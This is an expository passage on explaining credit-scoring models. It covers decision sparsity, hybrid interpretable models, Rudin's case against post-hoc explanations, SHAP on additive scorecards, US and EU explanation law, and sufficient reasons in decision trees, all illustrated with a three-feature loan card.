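The FICO pattern may be partly due to the baseline. If a typical borrower only just passes, almost any weakness will lead to refusal, and a refused borrower will have to match the baseline on most features to pass. A high SEV⁻ can therefore reflect a borderline baseline as well as a complicated decision.

A low SEV does not make the network locally transparent. A program computes SEV by running the network on altered inputs, so SEV is a post-hoc method when a lender applies it to an opaque model. But the result is perfectly faithful to the network for the alterations the program tested, because it ran each one on the network itself instead of on a simpler substitute.

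A model that uses all its coefficients can make sparser decisions than a sparse model. On the Adult data, a logistic regression with 88% of its coefficients set to zero had an average SEV⁺ of 1.95, and one that used nearly every coefficient averaged 2.30. After further training to lower SEV⁺, logistic regression used all its coefficients and averaged 1.00.

### Training a model to have short explanations

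The extra training adds a penalty to the usual measure of error. To lower SEV⁻, the procedure takes each training example that the model refuses and tries replacing one feature at a time with the baseline's value. It keeps the replacement that most reduces the predicted probability of refusal. If that brings the probability to 0.5 or below, there is nothing more to gain from the example. If the probability stays above 0.5, the excess counts against the model:

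penalty = average over refused examples of max(lowest probability after one replacement, 0.5)

The penalty therefore favours models in which a single change is enough. Another term penalises the model if it starts to refuse the baseline, because then neither variant would make sense. In the experiments, training optimised only for accuracy during the first 70 passes through the data and added the new terms for the last 30.

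Sun and colleagues conclude that this reduces SEV with negligible loss of accuracy. That is a fair description of the results on some of their datasets, but it understates the loss on FICO, where SEV was highest to begin with. For boosted trees, the average SEV⁻ on FICO fell from 3.58 to 1.84 and test accuracy fell from 73% to 69%. For the neural network, SEV⁻ fell from 2.83 to 1.52 and accuracy from 72% to 67%. Logistic regression did best, with SEV⁻ falling from 2.76 to 1.14 and accuracy falling by three percentage points. On the Adult data, boosted trees reached an average SEV⁻ of 1.00 and lost two points of accuracy. A lender with data like FICO's would have to decide whether shorter explanations are worth several more wrong decisions per hundred applicants.

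Some short explanations are also useless to the person who receives them because they involve features the person can't change, such as age. A lender may therefore want to exclude changes to age from the explanations. Sun and colleagues excluded changes to age and sex on the COMPAS data. For 34% of the people a linear model predicted would reoffend, no explanation remained, because changing all the other features still did not reverse the prediction. Training the model with this restriction cut the share to about 3% and lowered accuracy from 68% to 65%. Almost every explanation then involved the number of prior offences. They warn that such restrictions can obscure a model's bias, since an excluded feature can never appear in an explanation even if it drives the output.

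### Which baseline to use

A different baseline can change both the SEV⁻ value and the explanation. Suppose the lender compares the refused applicant with someone who gets the loan with 85 points and has two to five years of history, one late payment and a low debt ratio. Matching this person's history alone would bring the applicant to 75 points, and matching the debt ratio alone would bring them to 70. Neither is enough for the loan, but both changes together bring the total to 85, so SEV⁻ is now 2. Late payments were the whole explanation before and are not part of this one because both people have one late payment, but both explanations are correct about the card.

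A single typical baseline may be very different from the applicant. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, give the example of a 21-year-old with three years of credit history. Telling this applicant that 15 years of history would have secured the loan is sparse and true of the model, but a 21-year-old with that much history would have started borrowing at age six. They want explanations to involve few features, be close to the applicant and resemble real accepted cases.

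To reduce the distance, they sort the accepted cases into clusters and compare each applicant with the centre of the nearest one. An expert can check all the centres in advance because there are so few. In the experiments, this brought explanations closer to the applicants. They had expected each explanation to need more features as a result, but on three datasets, including German Credit, the explanations used fewer.

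A flexible baseline sometimes made the explanations considerably shorter while keeping them about as realistic. The program moves the baseline slightly, within a fixed limit, to a point that the model accepts more firmly, so fewer of the baseline's values are needed to outweigh the applicant's weaknesses. For one applicant in the FICO data, the single average baseline required three changes. The flexible baseline required two: a better external risk estimate and a much lower burden of revolving debt.

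For decision trees, every accepting leaf counts as a possible baseline. Before anyone applies, a program records at each question the routes to all the accepting leaves below it. When the tree refuses someone, the program searches back up that person's path for the route that requires changing the fewest features. If any question on the path has an accepting leaf directly on its other side, one change is enough and the value is 1. Under the loan card's decisions, the refused applicant would still need only one change, because the card accepts someone with the same short history and medium debt ratio but no late payments.

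Trees also offer a more direct way to lower the value. An existing algorithm can list an entire Rashomon set of sparse, nearly equally accurate trees. The researchers searched such sets for the tree with the lowest average and found trees that scored a perfect 1.00, giving shorter explanations without losing accuracy.

### Readable rules for some inputs

A lender can also use readable rules for most applicants and keep an opaque model for the difficult ones. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, compares this with a hospital where a nurse or junior doctor handles textbook cases and specialists handle unusual ones. Her hybrid rule sets give a positive output to any input that satisfies a rule in the positive set. Of the remaining inputs, those that satisfy a rule in the negative set get a negative output, and the rest go to the opaque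 model. The rules only have to pick out clear cases, which *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) calls "certainly positive" and "certainly negative".

Suppose the lender accepts everyone with no late payments and at least two years of history, refuses everyone with two or more late payments and a history of five years or less, and sends the rest to a neural network. The two rules agree with the loan card on all 12 kinds of applicant they cover. If those kinds make up 70% of applications, the hybrid model's coverage is 0.7. Wang calls this share the model's transparency, so a fully readable model scores 1 and a fully opaque one scores 0.

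Coverage measures how many people get a decision they can follow, not how well they can follow it. The hybrid is locally transparent for anyone covered by a rule. The applicant refused at 60 points has one late payment, so neither rule applies and the neural network decides. A manager does not understand the whole system but still knows some facts that hold for every applicant. For example, the lender never refuses a person with a clean record and three years of history.

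Wang's training procedure looks for rules that minimise

error − θ₂ × (share of inputs covered) + θ₁ × (number of rules).

The error is that of the whole hybrid, including the opaque model's mistakes on the inputs that reach it. A larger θ₂ favours more coverage and a larger θ₁ favours fewer rules. The search runs as follows:

1. Record the predictions of an opaque model that someone has already trained. It stays fixed throughout.
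2. Generate candidate rules from the data and discard those that cover too few examples to justify their penalty.
3. Start with no rules, so that every input goes to the opaque model.
4. At each step, choose at random whether to remove a rule, add a rule, or pick an example that the hybrid gets wrong and alter the rules to correct it.
5. Compare the new version with the old one. Improvements survive, and so do some changes for the worse, though less and less often as the search goes on. This helps the search avoid getting stuck on a mediocre set of rules.

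### How much coverage costs

Wang first measured what share of cases the rules could cover while the hybrid stayed as accurate as the opaque model alone. With a random forest as the opaque model, the rules covered 91% of credit card customers in a dataset on missed payments, 82% of released prisoners in one on reoffending, and 82% of respondents in a survey of juveniles exposed to violence. They covered only 10% of diabetes patients in a dataset on hospital readmission. None of the hybrids needed more than five rules. In the juvenile survey, a single rule with three conditions covered 78% of respondents when boosted trees handled the rest.

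That rule predicts only the negative outcome. Free coverage is probably easiest to get where one outcome is much more common and a large group of people clearly belong to it. If so, a lender might be able to give readable reasons to most of the people it accepts but few of those it refuses, even though refused applicants are more likely to want reasons.

Extending the rules to more cases eventually lowers accuracy. On the juvenile data, accuracy stayed almost constant until the rules covered about 70% of cases, then fell quickly while the number of rules rose. Wang also tried to predict which medical crowdfunding campaigns would raise less than 10% of their target. A neural network was right 96% of the time, and a hybrid whose seven rules covered 82% of campaigns was right 77% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Wang restricted the rules to information available at launch,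 while the network also used a week of data on donations and page views.

Her method does not let a lender choose the coverage in advance. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, ran it repeatedly with the same settings and got very different coverage, because the search is random. On the Adult data, a small increase in the reward for coverage could move coverage from 0 to 0.5. They adapted CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's three-rule list for Broward County, to require a minimum coverage. Their version, HybridCORELS, searches the possible rule lists exhaustively, skipping any branch it can prove contains no better list. Given enough computing time, it returns the best list that meets the requirement and can be built from the candidate rules.

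HybridCORELS can train its rules and its opaque model in either order. If the opaque model is trained first, the rules can cover inputs that it gets wrong. If the rules are trained first, the opaque model can specialise in the inputs they don't cover. Its training then weights each of those inputs *e*^α times as heavily as an input that the rules cover, or about 2.7 times as heavily when α = 1. Moderate specialisation usually helped, but when the rules covered nearly everything, a strongly specialised model could overfit the few remaining examples.

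On two census datasets, one on income and one on employment, HybridCORELS covered about 70% of people with no loss of accuracy compared with the opaque model alone. One of the employment models used four rules to cover 73% of people. On the COMPAS data, some hybrids were more accurate than the opaque model. One predicts no reoffending for people aged 30 or over with no more than three prior crimes, predicts reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five, and sends everyone else to a random forest. The rules cover 43% of people, and the hybrid is right 68.1% of the time, slightly better than the forest alone. Ferry and colleagues attribute such gains to the simplicity of the rules, which keeps the hybrid from fitting noise in the training data.

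### Who gets the readable decision

An average coverage of 0.7 could mean that the rules cover 90% of one group of applicants and 50% of another. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measure this gap as the difference between the highest and lowest coverage of any demographic group, 0.4 in this example. They tested four methods for training hybrids on three datasets and found substantial gaps, mainly at intermediate coverage. The gap must be zero when the rules cover everyone or no one. Requiring similar coverage across groups reduced the gap considerably with little loss of accuracy, at least for the methods that search exhaustively.

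Many hybrids may be about equally accurate, but some will use their rules for a given applicant while others use the opaque model. If *q* is the share of these hybrids whose rules cover the applicant, Jabbar Zare and colleagues define the arbitrariness of the assignment as 1 − 2|*q* − ½|. It is 0 when all the hybrids treat the applicant alike, 0.2 when nine out of ten do, and 1 when they split evenly. They found people with high values in real datasets. For such a person, whether anyone can follow the decision depends on which of several similarly accurate hybrids the lender happened to train.

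Wang suggests giving people the rules don't cover a post-hoc explanation of the opaque model's output. With a coverage of 0.7, the lender would need such explanations for only 30% of its decisions, though these would tend to be the hardest to explain.

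## How a transparent model replaces post-hoc explanations

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin opposes post-hoc explanations of the kind Wang suggests, because she thinks they can never be completely faithful to an opaque model.

### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

By an explanation, Rudin means a second model that replicates most of what the first one does. If *f* is the opaque model and *e* is the readable one, her argument runs as follows:

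1. Either *e* gives the same output as *f* on every input, or the two differ on at least one.
2. If they never differ, the lender can use *e* and discard *f*. The original model was interpretable all along, because *e* is a readable way of writing it.
3. If *f* has no readable form, every readable *e* must therefore differ from *f* on some input.
4. A person who receives an explanation cannot be sure that *e* is right in their case, so they have no good reason to trust the explanation or the model.
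5. With a transparent model, people read *f* itself. There is no *e* that could be wrong.

The first three steps are a matter of logic, and the loan card illustrates them. Someone might explain the card by saying that the lender accepts people with no late payments and refuses everyone else. This rule agrees with the card on 22 of the 27 kinds of applicant. It wrongly accepts people with no late payments, under two years of history and a high debt ratio, who get only 65 points. It wrongly refuses four kinds, including people with one late payment, over five years of history and a low debt ratio, who get 100. Correcting all five errors means adding conditions on history and debt, which can produce the much longer rule list given earlier.

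Step 4 is less secure. Rudin argues that an explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so nobody can trust its explanations. But a lender can run both models on each applicant. If the network refuses someone whom the explanation model would accept, the lender knows the explanation is wrong and can withhold it. The applicant, who sees neither model, has to rely on the lender to do this.

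The argument also depends on treating an explanation as a substitute for the whole model. The sentence "you would have got the loan with no late payments" is no such substitute, since it leaves out most of what the model does, but it can still be true, and a lender with an opaque network can check it by running the altered application. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, repeat Rudin's argument and describe post-hoc methods in general as fitting a local surrogate. That description fits LIME, but not a program like Sun and colleagues', which searches for counterfactuals by running the opaque model itself. So the fidelity argument is strong against surrogate models, but it gives no reason to doubt an individual statement that someone has tested on the original model.

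### The right output for the wrong reason

An explanation model can match the original model's outputs almost perfectly while using completely different features. Rudin considers this kind of error more important, and comparing outputs would not reveal it.

Her example is predicting reoffending. Most models that do this use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race in the data she has seen, someone could build a fairly accurate explanation model that uses race. A defendant might then read that the original model predicts an arrest because they are black, although race is not one of its inputs.

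She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS's scores, found that race still mattered after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. In that case, the race term in a linear model might only reflect a part of the effect of age that a straight line misses. Anyone could settle the question by reading COMPAS if its owner published it. (They would learn whether race is an input. Whether the scores are fair is a further question, because a model that ignores race can still treat groups very differently.)

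She suggests that researchers call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. In her view, many of the methods show how predictions relate to the features, which is useful but doesn't show how the model calculates the predictions.

The distinction also qualifies step 2 of her argument. The rule list makes the same decisions as the loan card but does not show the points behind them. A readable *e* that always agrees with *f* can replace *f* for making decisions and still explain poorly how *f* made them.

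People who read the model can also see what it leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, so judges have to combine it with the COMPAS score themselves. She suspects many judges do not know this. They could not learn it from a list of the features that counted most against a defendant, because the list would also leave out hundreds of other facts. A loan officer with the card can see that it has no line for income. If an applicant's income has just doubled, the officer knows that the 60 points do not reflect the increase and can consider whether it makes up for 20 points.

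A transparent model also makes input errors easier to find. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of surveys will contain an error. For 130 independent entries, the share would be 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. An explanation that names the top few factors will often leave out the mistyped one. The loan card has only three entries to check, and the applicant can see what each is worth.

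### What a Shapley value returns for an additive model

Feature attributions allow a more exact comparison between reading a model and explaining it afterwards, because the post-hoc method's result for an additive model can be worked out in advance. SHAP bases its attributions on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's earnings among its members according to what each member adds. In SHAP, the members are the features, and the earnings are the difference between the model's output for the applicant and a typical output.

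The attribution of feature *j* is

φⱼ = sum over all *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *p* is the number of features and *S* runs through every set of features that does not contain *j*, including the empty set. To find *v*(*S*), a program gives the features in *S* the applicant's values, gives the other features the values of each person in a reference group in turn, and averages the outputs. The second bracket is the change in that average when feature *j* also switches to the applicant's value.

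The first bracket is a weight. It is the probability that exactly the features in *S* switch before *j* when the features switch to the applicant's values one at a time in random order. The weights add up to 1 because each order has exactly one set of features, possibly empty, before *j*.

An additive model adds one value *g*ₖ(*x*ₖ) per feature to a constant *b*₀, so

*v*(*S*) = *b*₀ + (sum of *g*ₖ(*x*ₖ) for *k* in *S*) + (sum of the average *g*ₖ for *k* not in *S*).

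When *j* joins *S*, its term changes from the average of *g*ⱼ to *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) and every other term stays the same. Hence

*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) = *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − average of *g*ⱼ.

The right-hand side does not depend on *S*. A weighted average of identical numbers is that number, so

φⱼ = *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − average of *g*ⱼ over the reference group.

Suppose the reference group consists of applicants the lender only just accepted, and they average 82 points in total, with 14 for credit history, 46 for late payments and 22 for the debt ratio. The table shows the full calculation of the attribution of late payments for the applicant with 60 points.

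| Features already at the applicant's values | Weight | Average total before late payments switch | Average total after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 82 | 66 | −16 |
| credit history | 1/6 | 78 | 62 | −16 |
| debt ratio | 1/6 | 80 | 64 | −16 |
| credit history and debt ratio | 1/3 | 76 | 60 | −16 |

The shorter calculation is 30 − 46 = −16. The same subtraction gives −4 for credit history and −2 for the debt ratio, and the three attributions add up to −22, the difference between the applicant's score and the group's average. Each SHAP attribution is the applicant's points for that feature, which are printed on the card, minus the reference group's average.

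For an opaque model of FICO's credit data, which has 23 features, each attribution involves more than four million sets of features, so programs usually have to estimate it from a sample unless the model has a structure they can exploit. An additive model of the same data requires only one subtraction per feature, or 23 in total.

The shortcut works only for the total score. Compared with the 95-point baseline applicant of the previous section, the refused applicant loses 15 points for history and 20 for late payments. But if the program explains the refusal instead of the score, it attributes the refusal entirely to late payments and not at all to history, because switching the late payments always reverses the decision and switching the history never does. Both sets of attributions are exact, so the lender has to decide whether the applicant needs an explanation of the score or of the refusal.

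Attributing an interaction's effect to individual features also requires a decision about how to divide it. Suppose the lender added a rule that subtracts 25 points from anyone who has both a short history and a high debt ratio. For an applicant with both, compared with a baseline applicant who has neither, the Shapley formula would assign half of the deduction to each feature. A person reading the rule can see that the 25 points are subtracted for the combination, and splitting them equally is a convention that adds no information about the model.

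Some versions of SHAP fill in the missing features using only people who resemble the applicant on the features in *S*, rather than everyone in the reference group. If the data include age, and young people tend to have short histories, learning that an applicant is 21 lowers their expected total. SHAP then attributes part of a low total to age, even though the card awards no points for it. Rudin has a similar worry about race, but here the lender can catch the error by looking at the card.

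### The main reason depends on the baseline

In the subtraction *g*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − average of *g*ⱼ, the scorecard supplies the first term, but somebody has to choose the second. Lenders have long faced this choice when turning scorecard points into short statements of why an applicant was refused, often called reason codes. They calculate how far the applicant falls short of some standard on each feature and report the largest shortfalls.

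The obvious standard is the maximum number of points for each feature. Two others are the average among barely accepted applicants and the average among all applicants. Suppose the averages among all applicants are 26 points for history, 36 for late payments and 18 for the debt ratio.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Shortfall from the maximum | Shortfall from barely accepted applicants | Shortfall from all applicants |
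|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 30 | 4 | 16 |
| Late payments | 30 | 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Debt ratio | 20 | 10 | 2 | −2 |

The main reason for the refusal is a short credit history if the applicant is compared with the maximum or with the average applicant, but it is the late payment if the comparison is with people who barely got a loan. The debt ratio is the third reason by two of these standards and counts slightly in the applicant's favour by the other. The reasons differ only because the standard of comparison changes. The model is known, and the card, the applicant and the decision are the same in every column.

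The disagreement makes sense once one knows who the barely accepted applicants are. The averages of 14, 46 and 22 could come from a group of 30 people like this:

- 19 people with under two years of history, no late payments and a medium debt ratio (80 points)
- 2 people with two to five years of history, no late payments and a high debt ratio (80 points)
- 6 people with two to five years of history, one late payment and a low debt ratio (85 points)
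- 3 people with under two years of history, no late payments and a low debt ratio (90 points)

Twenty-two of the 30 have a credit history as short as the refused applicant's, but they still got loans. Unlike the applicant, most of them have a clean payment record.

The maximum is harder to defend as a standard for this applicant, who needed 80 points, not 120. It also favours features with a wide range of points, even when hardly anyone gets the most. But it is the only one of these standards that a person can apply using just the card. The averages come from records of other applicants, and they change when the mix of applicants changes. If an advertising campaign attracted many customers with long histories and poor payment records, average points would rise for history and fall for late payments. A refused applicant could then get a different main reason from someone with an identical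 application a year earlier, although the lender had not changed the card.

The barely accepted group is probably the most useful comparison for someone who wants to know how they differ from people who succeeded. A manager who wants to know what is unusual about an application would learn more by comparing it with all applications. Which comparison a reader wants can't be determined from the card, so a lender could at least state the baseline when it gives the reason.

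### How US lenders select their reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders who refuse an application to disclose the principal reasons. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, the law does not mandate any one method for selecting those reasons from a credit scoring system. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. A lender can identify the features on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who scored "at or slightly above the minimum passing score".

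These are the last two columns of the table above, and they give different main reasons for the same refusal. The commentary also permits any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. It does not mention the maximum. A lender might argue that the maximum qualifies, because for this applicant it produces the same first two reasons, in the same order, as the comparison with all applicants. However, the results of those two methods could differ for another applicant.

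With only three features, the choice of baseline may have little effect on what the applicant reads, because the lender could list all three. The CFPB does not set a number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. A lender with Hoadley's 27-feature scorecard would have to leave out most of the features, and the baseline would help determine which ones it lists.

The rules on accuracy are stricter. The stated reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness. A lender would therefore be in breach if it relied on a surrogate that attributed the decision to a feature the model doesn't use. This is unlikely to happen by accident with the loan card, because the only features to choose from are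 the three on the card. But the rule against omitting principal reasons doesn't determine which reasons are principal, and under the permitted methods that depends on the baseline.

An applicant learns very little from a notice that complies with US law. The CFPB doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A refused applicant might see only "late payments; length of credit history", with no points, cut-off or baseline. The lender must therefore give true reasons but doesn't have to show anyone the model, which is similar to what Zhong and colleagues propose.

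Some refusals can be explained without a baseline. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it has to give the bankruptcy as the reason. The value of that one feature determines the output regardless of the others, which makes it a sufficient reason, the subject of the next section. Where a lender combines a scoring system with a loan officer's judgement, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed. The same approach would suit Wang's hybrids, although the requirement wasn't written for them. An applicant refused under a readable rule would get that rule as the reason. If the opaque model made the decision, the reasons would have to come from that model, and it would be difficult to make sure they were accurate.

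In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on how the notice requirements apply to decisions based on complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The commentary itself contains no exception for complex models.

### What EU law requires about a single decision

European law focuses on a person's ability to challenge the decision. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows such decisions only in limited circumstances. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the result.

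The leading case on what information is meaningful is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated that her credit was very good, even though the phone company had refused her because of its assessment.

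An Austrian court appointed an expert to specify what CK should receive. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. In the loan example, this would mean giving the applicant the card with their three rows marked. The expert also wanted CK to see scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

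The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and of its result in their case. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the process is complex. The Court also held that merely sending a complex mathematical formula, or describing every step in detail, does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

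This second holding affects the claim that transparent models need fewer explanations. A model is locally transparent, in the sense used here, if a person can follow every step, but a list of those steps may still fail as a legal explanation. The loan card would probably fare better than most models, since it is not a complex formula and its steps for one applicant fit in a sentence. A forecast that requires 3,650 rounds of arithmetic would not fare better, even though each round is simple.

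The Court suggested something shorter for cases like CK's. The Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The lender can work this out from the card:

- With no late payments, the applicant would have had 80 points and received the loan.
- With over five years of credit history, they would have had 90 and received it.
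- With two to five years of history, they would have had 75, and with a low debt ratio 70, so neither change alone would have been enough.

This list covers every improvement to a single feature and requires no reference group, so it avoids the baseline problem. The lender still has to decide whether to include combinations of changes.

The Court's suggestion doesn't force lenders to use transparent models, because a lender with an opaque network could produce an equally accurate list by running the network on the altered applications. But a transparent model makes the list easier to check and the procedure and principles much easier to state. Checking matters because a company's account can be wrong, as in CK's case, where the information she received did not match the assessment behind the refusal. If a company objects that the full information contains trade secrets, it must give the information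 to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access in such cases, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision was based on the system's output, significantly affects the person, and in their view adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer looked at a score before refusing the loan.

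In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed several parts of the Act but did not amend Article 86. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so the right to an explanation formally applies already. But according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. Since Article 86 covers only high-risk systems on that list, it probably has little practical effect on lending before then. Even afterwards, the Act will apply to private operators of systems already in use only if the design of those systems changes significantly. A lender that put its scoring system into service in 2025 and has not significantly changed the design would therefore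 seem to have no duty under Article 86, though its duties under the GDPR would continue.

### Approximating, selecting and comparing

A lender that uses the loan card can skip the part of post-hoc work that involves approximating the model. It doesn't have to fit a surrogate, measure the surrogate's fidelity, or judge whether a sample of the feature sets was large enough. This is true even if the card is less accurate than an opaque model.

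Selecting and comparing are different because they depend on the reader's limits and purposes. Datta and colleagues observe that someone could explain a neural network by reporting all of its weights, but that when an explanation contains too much information, people need outputs that are simpler, sparse and contrastive (framed as a comparison with some alternative). They note that interpretable models can also be hard to interpret when they have too many features or the features are too heavily engineered. A 27-feature scorecard gives an applicant 27 true facts about one refusal, so a person or program has to pick out a few.

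A program that takes the card and an average and returns "late payments" produces a post-hoc explanation by the definition used here. Transparent models can therefore still need post-hoc explanations, but not approximate ones. For additive models, the calculations are short enough to do by hand.

A lender can still mislead people by selecting which reasons to give. If it did not want to draw attention to credit history, perhaps because young applicants tend to have little of it, it could compare refused applicants with the barely accepted group and give late payments as the only reason. An auditor with the card and the applicants' records could recalculate the shortfalls against every baseline in a few minutes and see that credit history has the largest shortfall against the other two. If the lender used an opaque network, the auditor would first have to find out whether the attributions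 described the network.

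## Finding the smallest sufficient reason for an output

If a lender automatically refuses bankrupt applicants, bankruptcy alone determines the decision. Determining a decision on the loan card takes at least two facts, and two are often enough. The refused applicant gets 10 points for a short credit history and 30 for one late payment. The debt ratio can add at most 30 more, so the total cannot exceed 70 and the lender would refuse this applicant whatever their debts were.

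### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A set of features is a sufficient reason for an output if those features, at the values they have in the input, guarantee the output whatever values the other features take. For a model *f*, an input *v* and a set of features *S*, the condition is

for every input *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*).

The set of all features is always sufficient, so *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) also requires a reason to be irreducible, meaning that it stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. To test whether a set is sufficient on the loan card, a person gives every other feature its best value and checks whether the total reaches 80.

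| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Highest possible total | Refusal guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 + 50 + 30 = 90 | no |
| Late payments | 40 + 30 + 30 = 100 | no |
| Debt ratio | 40 + 50 + 20 = 110 | no |
| Credit history and late payments | 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 | yes |
| Credit history and debt ratio | 10 + 50 + 20 = 80 | no |
| Late payments and debt ratio | 40 + 30 + 20 = 90 | no |

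The applicant's only irreducible reason is therefore the combination of the short history and the late payment, and the debt ratio is redundant. This test is stricter than decision sparsity, which compares the applicant with one baseline, and where the late payment alone was enough.

A contrastive reason explains why the output was not different. It is an irreducible set of features that could change the output if only their values changed. The refused applicant has two, the credit history and the late payments, since a better value for either could have secured the loan. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive reason, since otherwise someone could reverse the decision without changing any of the features that are supposed to guarantee it. Izza and colleagues prove that the irreducible sets with this property are exactly the irreducible sufficient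 reasons, so a program that has found all the contrastive reasons can work out the sufficient ones.

Some outputs have several sufficient reasons. An applicant with under two years of history, two or more late payments and a high debt ratio gets 25 points, and any two of these weaknesses guarantee a refusal. The lender can give any of three equally short reasons, so some choice remains even without a baseline. Two features settle the decision for 24 of the 27 kinds of applicant, and the decisions for the other three depend on all the features.

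A sufficient reason must guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, including combinations that may never occur. Two or more late payments guarantee a refusal for everyone except people with over five years of history and a low debt ratio, who get exactly 80 points. If no such people existed, two or more late payments would be a sufficient reason on their own. One version of Izza and colleagues' method lets the user rule out impossible combinations.

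The definition also works for numerical outputs. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) treats two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount. Suppose the lender wants to explain the score of 60 instead of the refusal. With the applicant's history and payment record fixed, the total can range from 45 to 70. Those two features are a sufficient reason if the lender tolerates a difference of 15 points, but the debt ratio is no longer redundant if the lender tolerates only 10.

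### Why a path through a tree can be too long

The obvious way to explain a decision tree's output is to list the conditions along the path the input followed. These conditions always guarantee the output, but some may be unnecessary.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has at least one of *d* warning flags:

*f* = *x*₁ OR *x*₂ OR … OR *x*_d

A tree for this rule checks one flag at a time and stops at the first one present. If an applicant has only the last flag, the path contains *d* conditions, *d* − 1 for the absent flags and one for the last flag, even though the last flag alone guarantees the refusal.

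Izza and colleagues prove that every accurate tree for this function has such a path. Whichever flag the tree checks first, the output is determined if that flag is present; otherwise, the tree must compute the same function on the remaining flags. Changing the order of the checks only changes which applicant has the long path. Even the smallest possible tree can therefore have a path *d* times as long as the shortest reason for its output.

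The loan card has the same problem on a smaller scale. Every path in a tree contains a condition on the feature in the first question, and for each of the three features there is someone whose decision does not depend on it:

- If the first question is about late payments, that condition is redundant for someone with two or more late payments, over five years of history and a low debt ratio. The other two features guarantee at least 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 points.
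- If it is about credit history, the condition is redundant for someone with under two years of history, no late payments and a medium debt ratio, who is sure of at least 50 + 20 + 10 = 80.
- If it is about the debt ratio, the condition is redundant for someone with two to five years of history, no late payments and a high debt ratio, who is sure of at least 25 + 50 + 5 = 80.

Every tree that reproduces the card has at least one redundant path. Izza and colleagues show that a tree has no redundant paths only if the conditions on every path form an irreducible reason, and they argue that very few functions can be represented by such a tree.

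Redundant conditions can be misleading as well as tedious. One published tree predicts that a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes will reoffend. The age and the prior offences are enough to guarantee this prediction, but the juvenile record also appears on the path, so a reader might conclude that having no juvenile crimes counted against the defendant.

### How common redundant paths are

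In an earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), the same three researchers trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs. They limited the trees from the first, a commercial package from Interpretable AI, to a depth of six. The second, ITI, often grew deeper trees.

| Average result | Interpretable AI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with a redundant condition | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Possible inputs that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |

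On most datasets, roughly a fifth to a third of the conditions on a redundant path were unnecessary. With Interpretable AI's package, 73% of the paths were redundant on a lending dataset, 38% on the German Credit data, and none on a dataset of handwritten digits. The second row of the table counts every possible combination of feature values equally, so if real applicants cluster in certain combinations, the share of people with a redundant path could be much higher or lower.

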